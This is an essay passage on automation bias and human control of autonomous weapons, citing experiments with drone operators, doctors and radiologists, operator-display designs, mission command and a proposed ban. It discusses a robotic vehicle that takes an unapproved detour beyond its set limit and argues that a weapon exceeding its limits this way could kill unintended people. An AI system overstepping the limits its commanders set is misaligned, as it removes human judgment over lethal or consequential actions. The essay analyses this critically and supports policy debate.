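In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments on decisions to kill. Participants played drone operators, and the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the destruction after air strikes so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, and had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, even though they had already committed to an answer. Their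 initial choices were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final ones only about half the time. The participants were not soldiers and nobody could die, so the size of the effect may not carry over to war.

Doctors are a relevant comparison because they are trained professionals who make serious decisions. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a chatbot that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73 percent, while the others, who received sound advice, averaged 85 percent. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its answers critically.

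Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. When Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms in a 2023 experiment, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced and from 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't reliably prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second officer to approve each strike might therefore achieve less than an army expects.

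Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helps. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or a computer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were somewhat wary of the computer. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more.

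Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. If a computer identifies targets correctly 95 percent of the time and an operator manages 70 percent, the operator makes fewer errors by accepting the computer's identifications. But then he contributes little to accuracy, and the better the software gets, the less reason he has to check for himself. An army that keeps him only to prevent errors will eventually want to remove him. If he is there to judge whether an attack is warranted, the computer's accuracy doesn't make him redundant, because the computer doesn't make that judgment.

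### Better controls, command or a ban

The most hopeful conclusion is that designers and instructors can make human control real. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want commanders to train with autonomous weapons until they know the weapons' limits and feel responsible for what they do. The expert forum on Europe's Future Combat Air System has built a demonstrator for this purpose. Its screen labels a vehicle as a Russian air defence system with 83 percent probability, marks the gun and radar that led to this result, and lets the operator ask for more information before attacking.

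Such a screen is clearly better than a name with a score, but it still can't show the operator how the software identified the marked object as a radar. If he investigates every target, the army loses most of the speed it bought the system for. If he doesn't, he has to trust the software, and an exact figure like 83 percent may make him trust it more. Control of this kind is possible, but only if the army attacks fewer targets.

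An army could at least test whether its operators are paying attention. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fictitious images of weapons into scans, and an army could add invented civilians to a list of proposed targets in training. If operators approve these as targets, their control is only nominal, whatever the directive requires.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think control is the wrong aim. They want armies to treat autonomous machines somewhat like subordinates under mission command, a tradition in which a commander sets a mission's purpose and limits and leaves its execution to others. They argue that constant supervision slows the machine and gives the enemy a radio link to jam. They also deny that a responsibility gap exists, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment.

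Their detailed example is a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's report doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

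This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance. A weapon that exceeded its limits in the same way might attack people whom the commander had not meant to kill, and her later approval would not help them. The comparison with subordinates also fails on dignity. A general who tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge need not consider each enemy soldier, because the lieutenant can do so, and can hold fire if he finds an attack lawful but unwarranted. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. Human command is enough when the mission is so narrow that the commander has already made the judgement herself, but otherwise she is delegating it to a machine that can't make it.

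Many opponents of autonomous weapons draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If control so easily becomes nominal, they argue, states should ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, as the Red Cross proposes, instead of debating how much control is meaningful. A practical advantage of such a ban is that inspectors can more easily examine what a weapon's target profile represents than what an officer was thinking. The ban would also prohibit the five-minute attack on soldiers an officer is watching, but supporters may accept this, because a rule allowing such attacks would rely on armies to judge honestly how well they knew the situation.

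But the ban would not have stopped Lavender, because people approved the targets. It might even encourage armies to keep an operator just to press a button, so that their weapons would not count as autonomous. Protecting people from nominal control also requires a rule for software that proposes targets, and the negotiators in Geneva have deleted the one they had.
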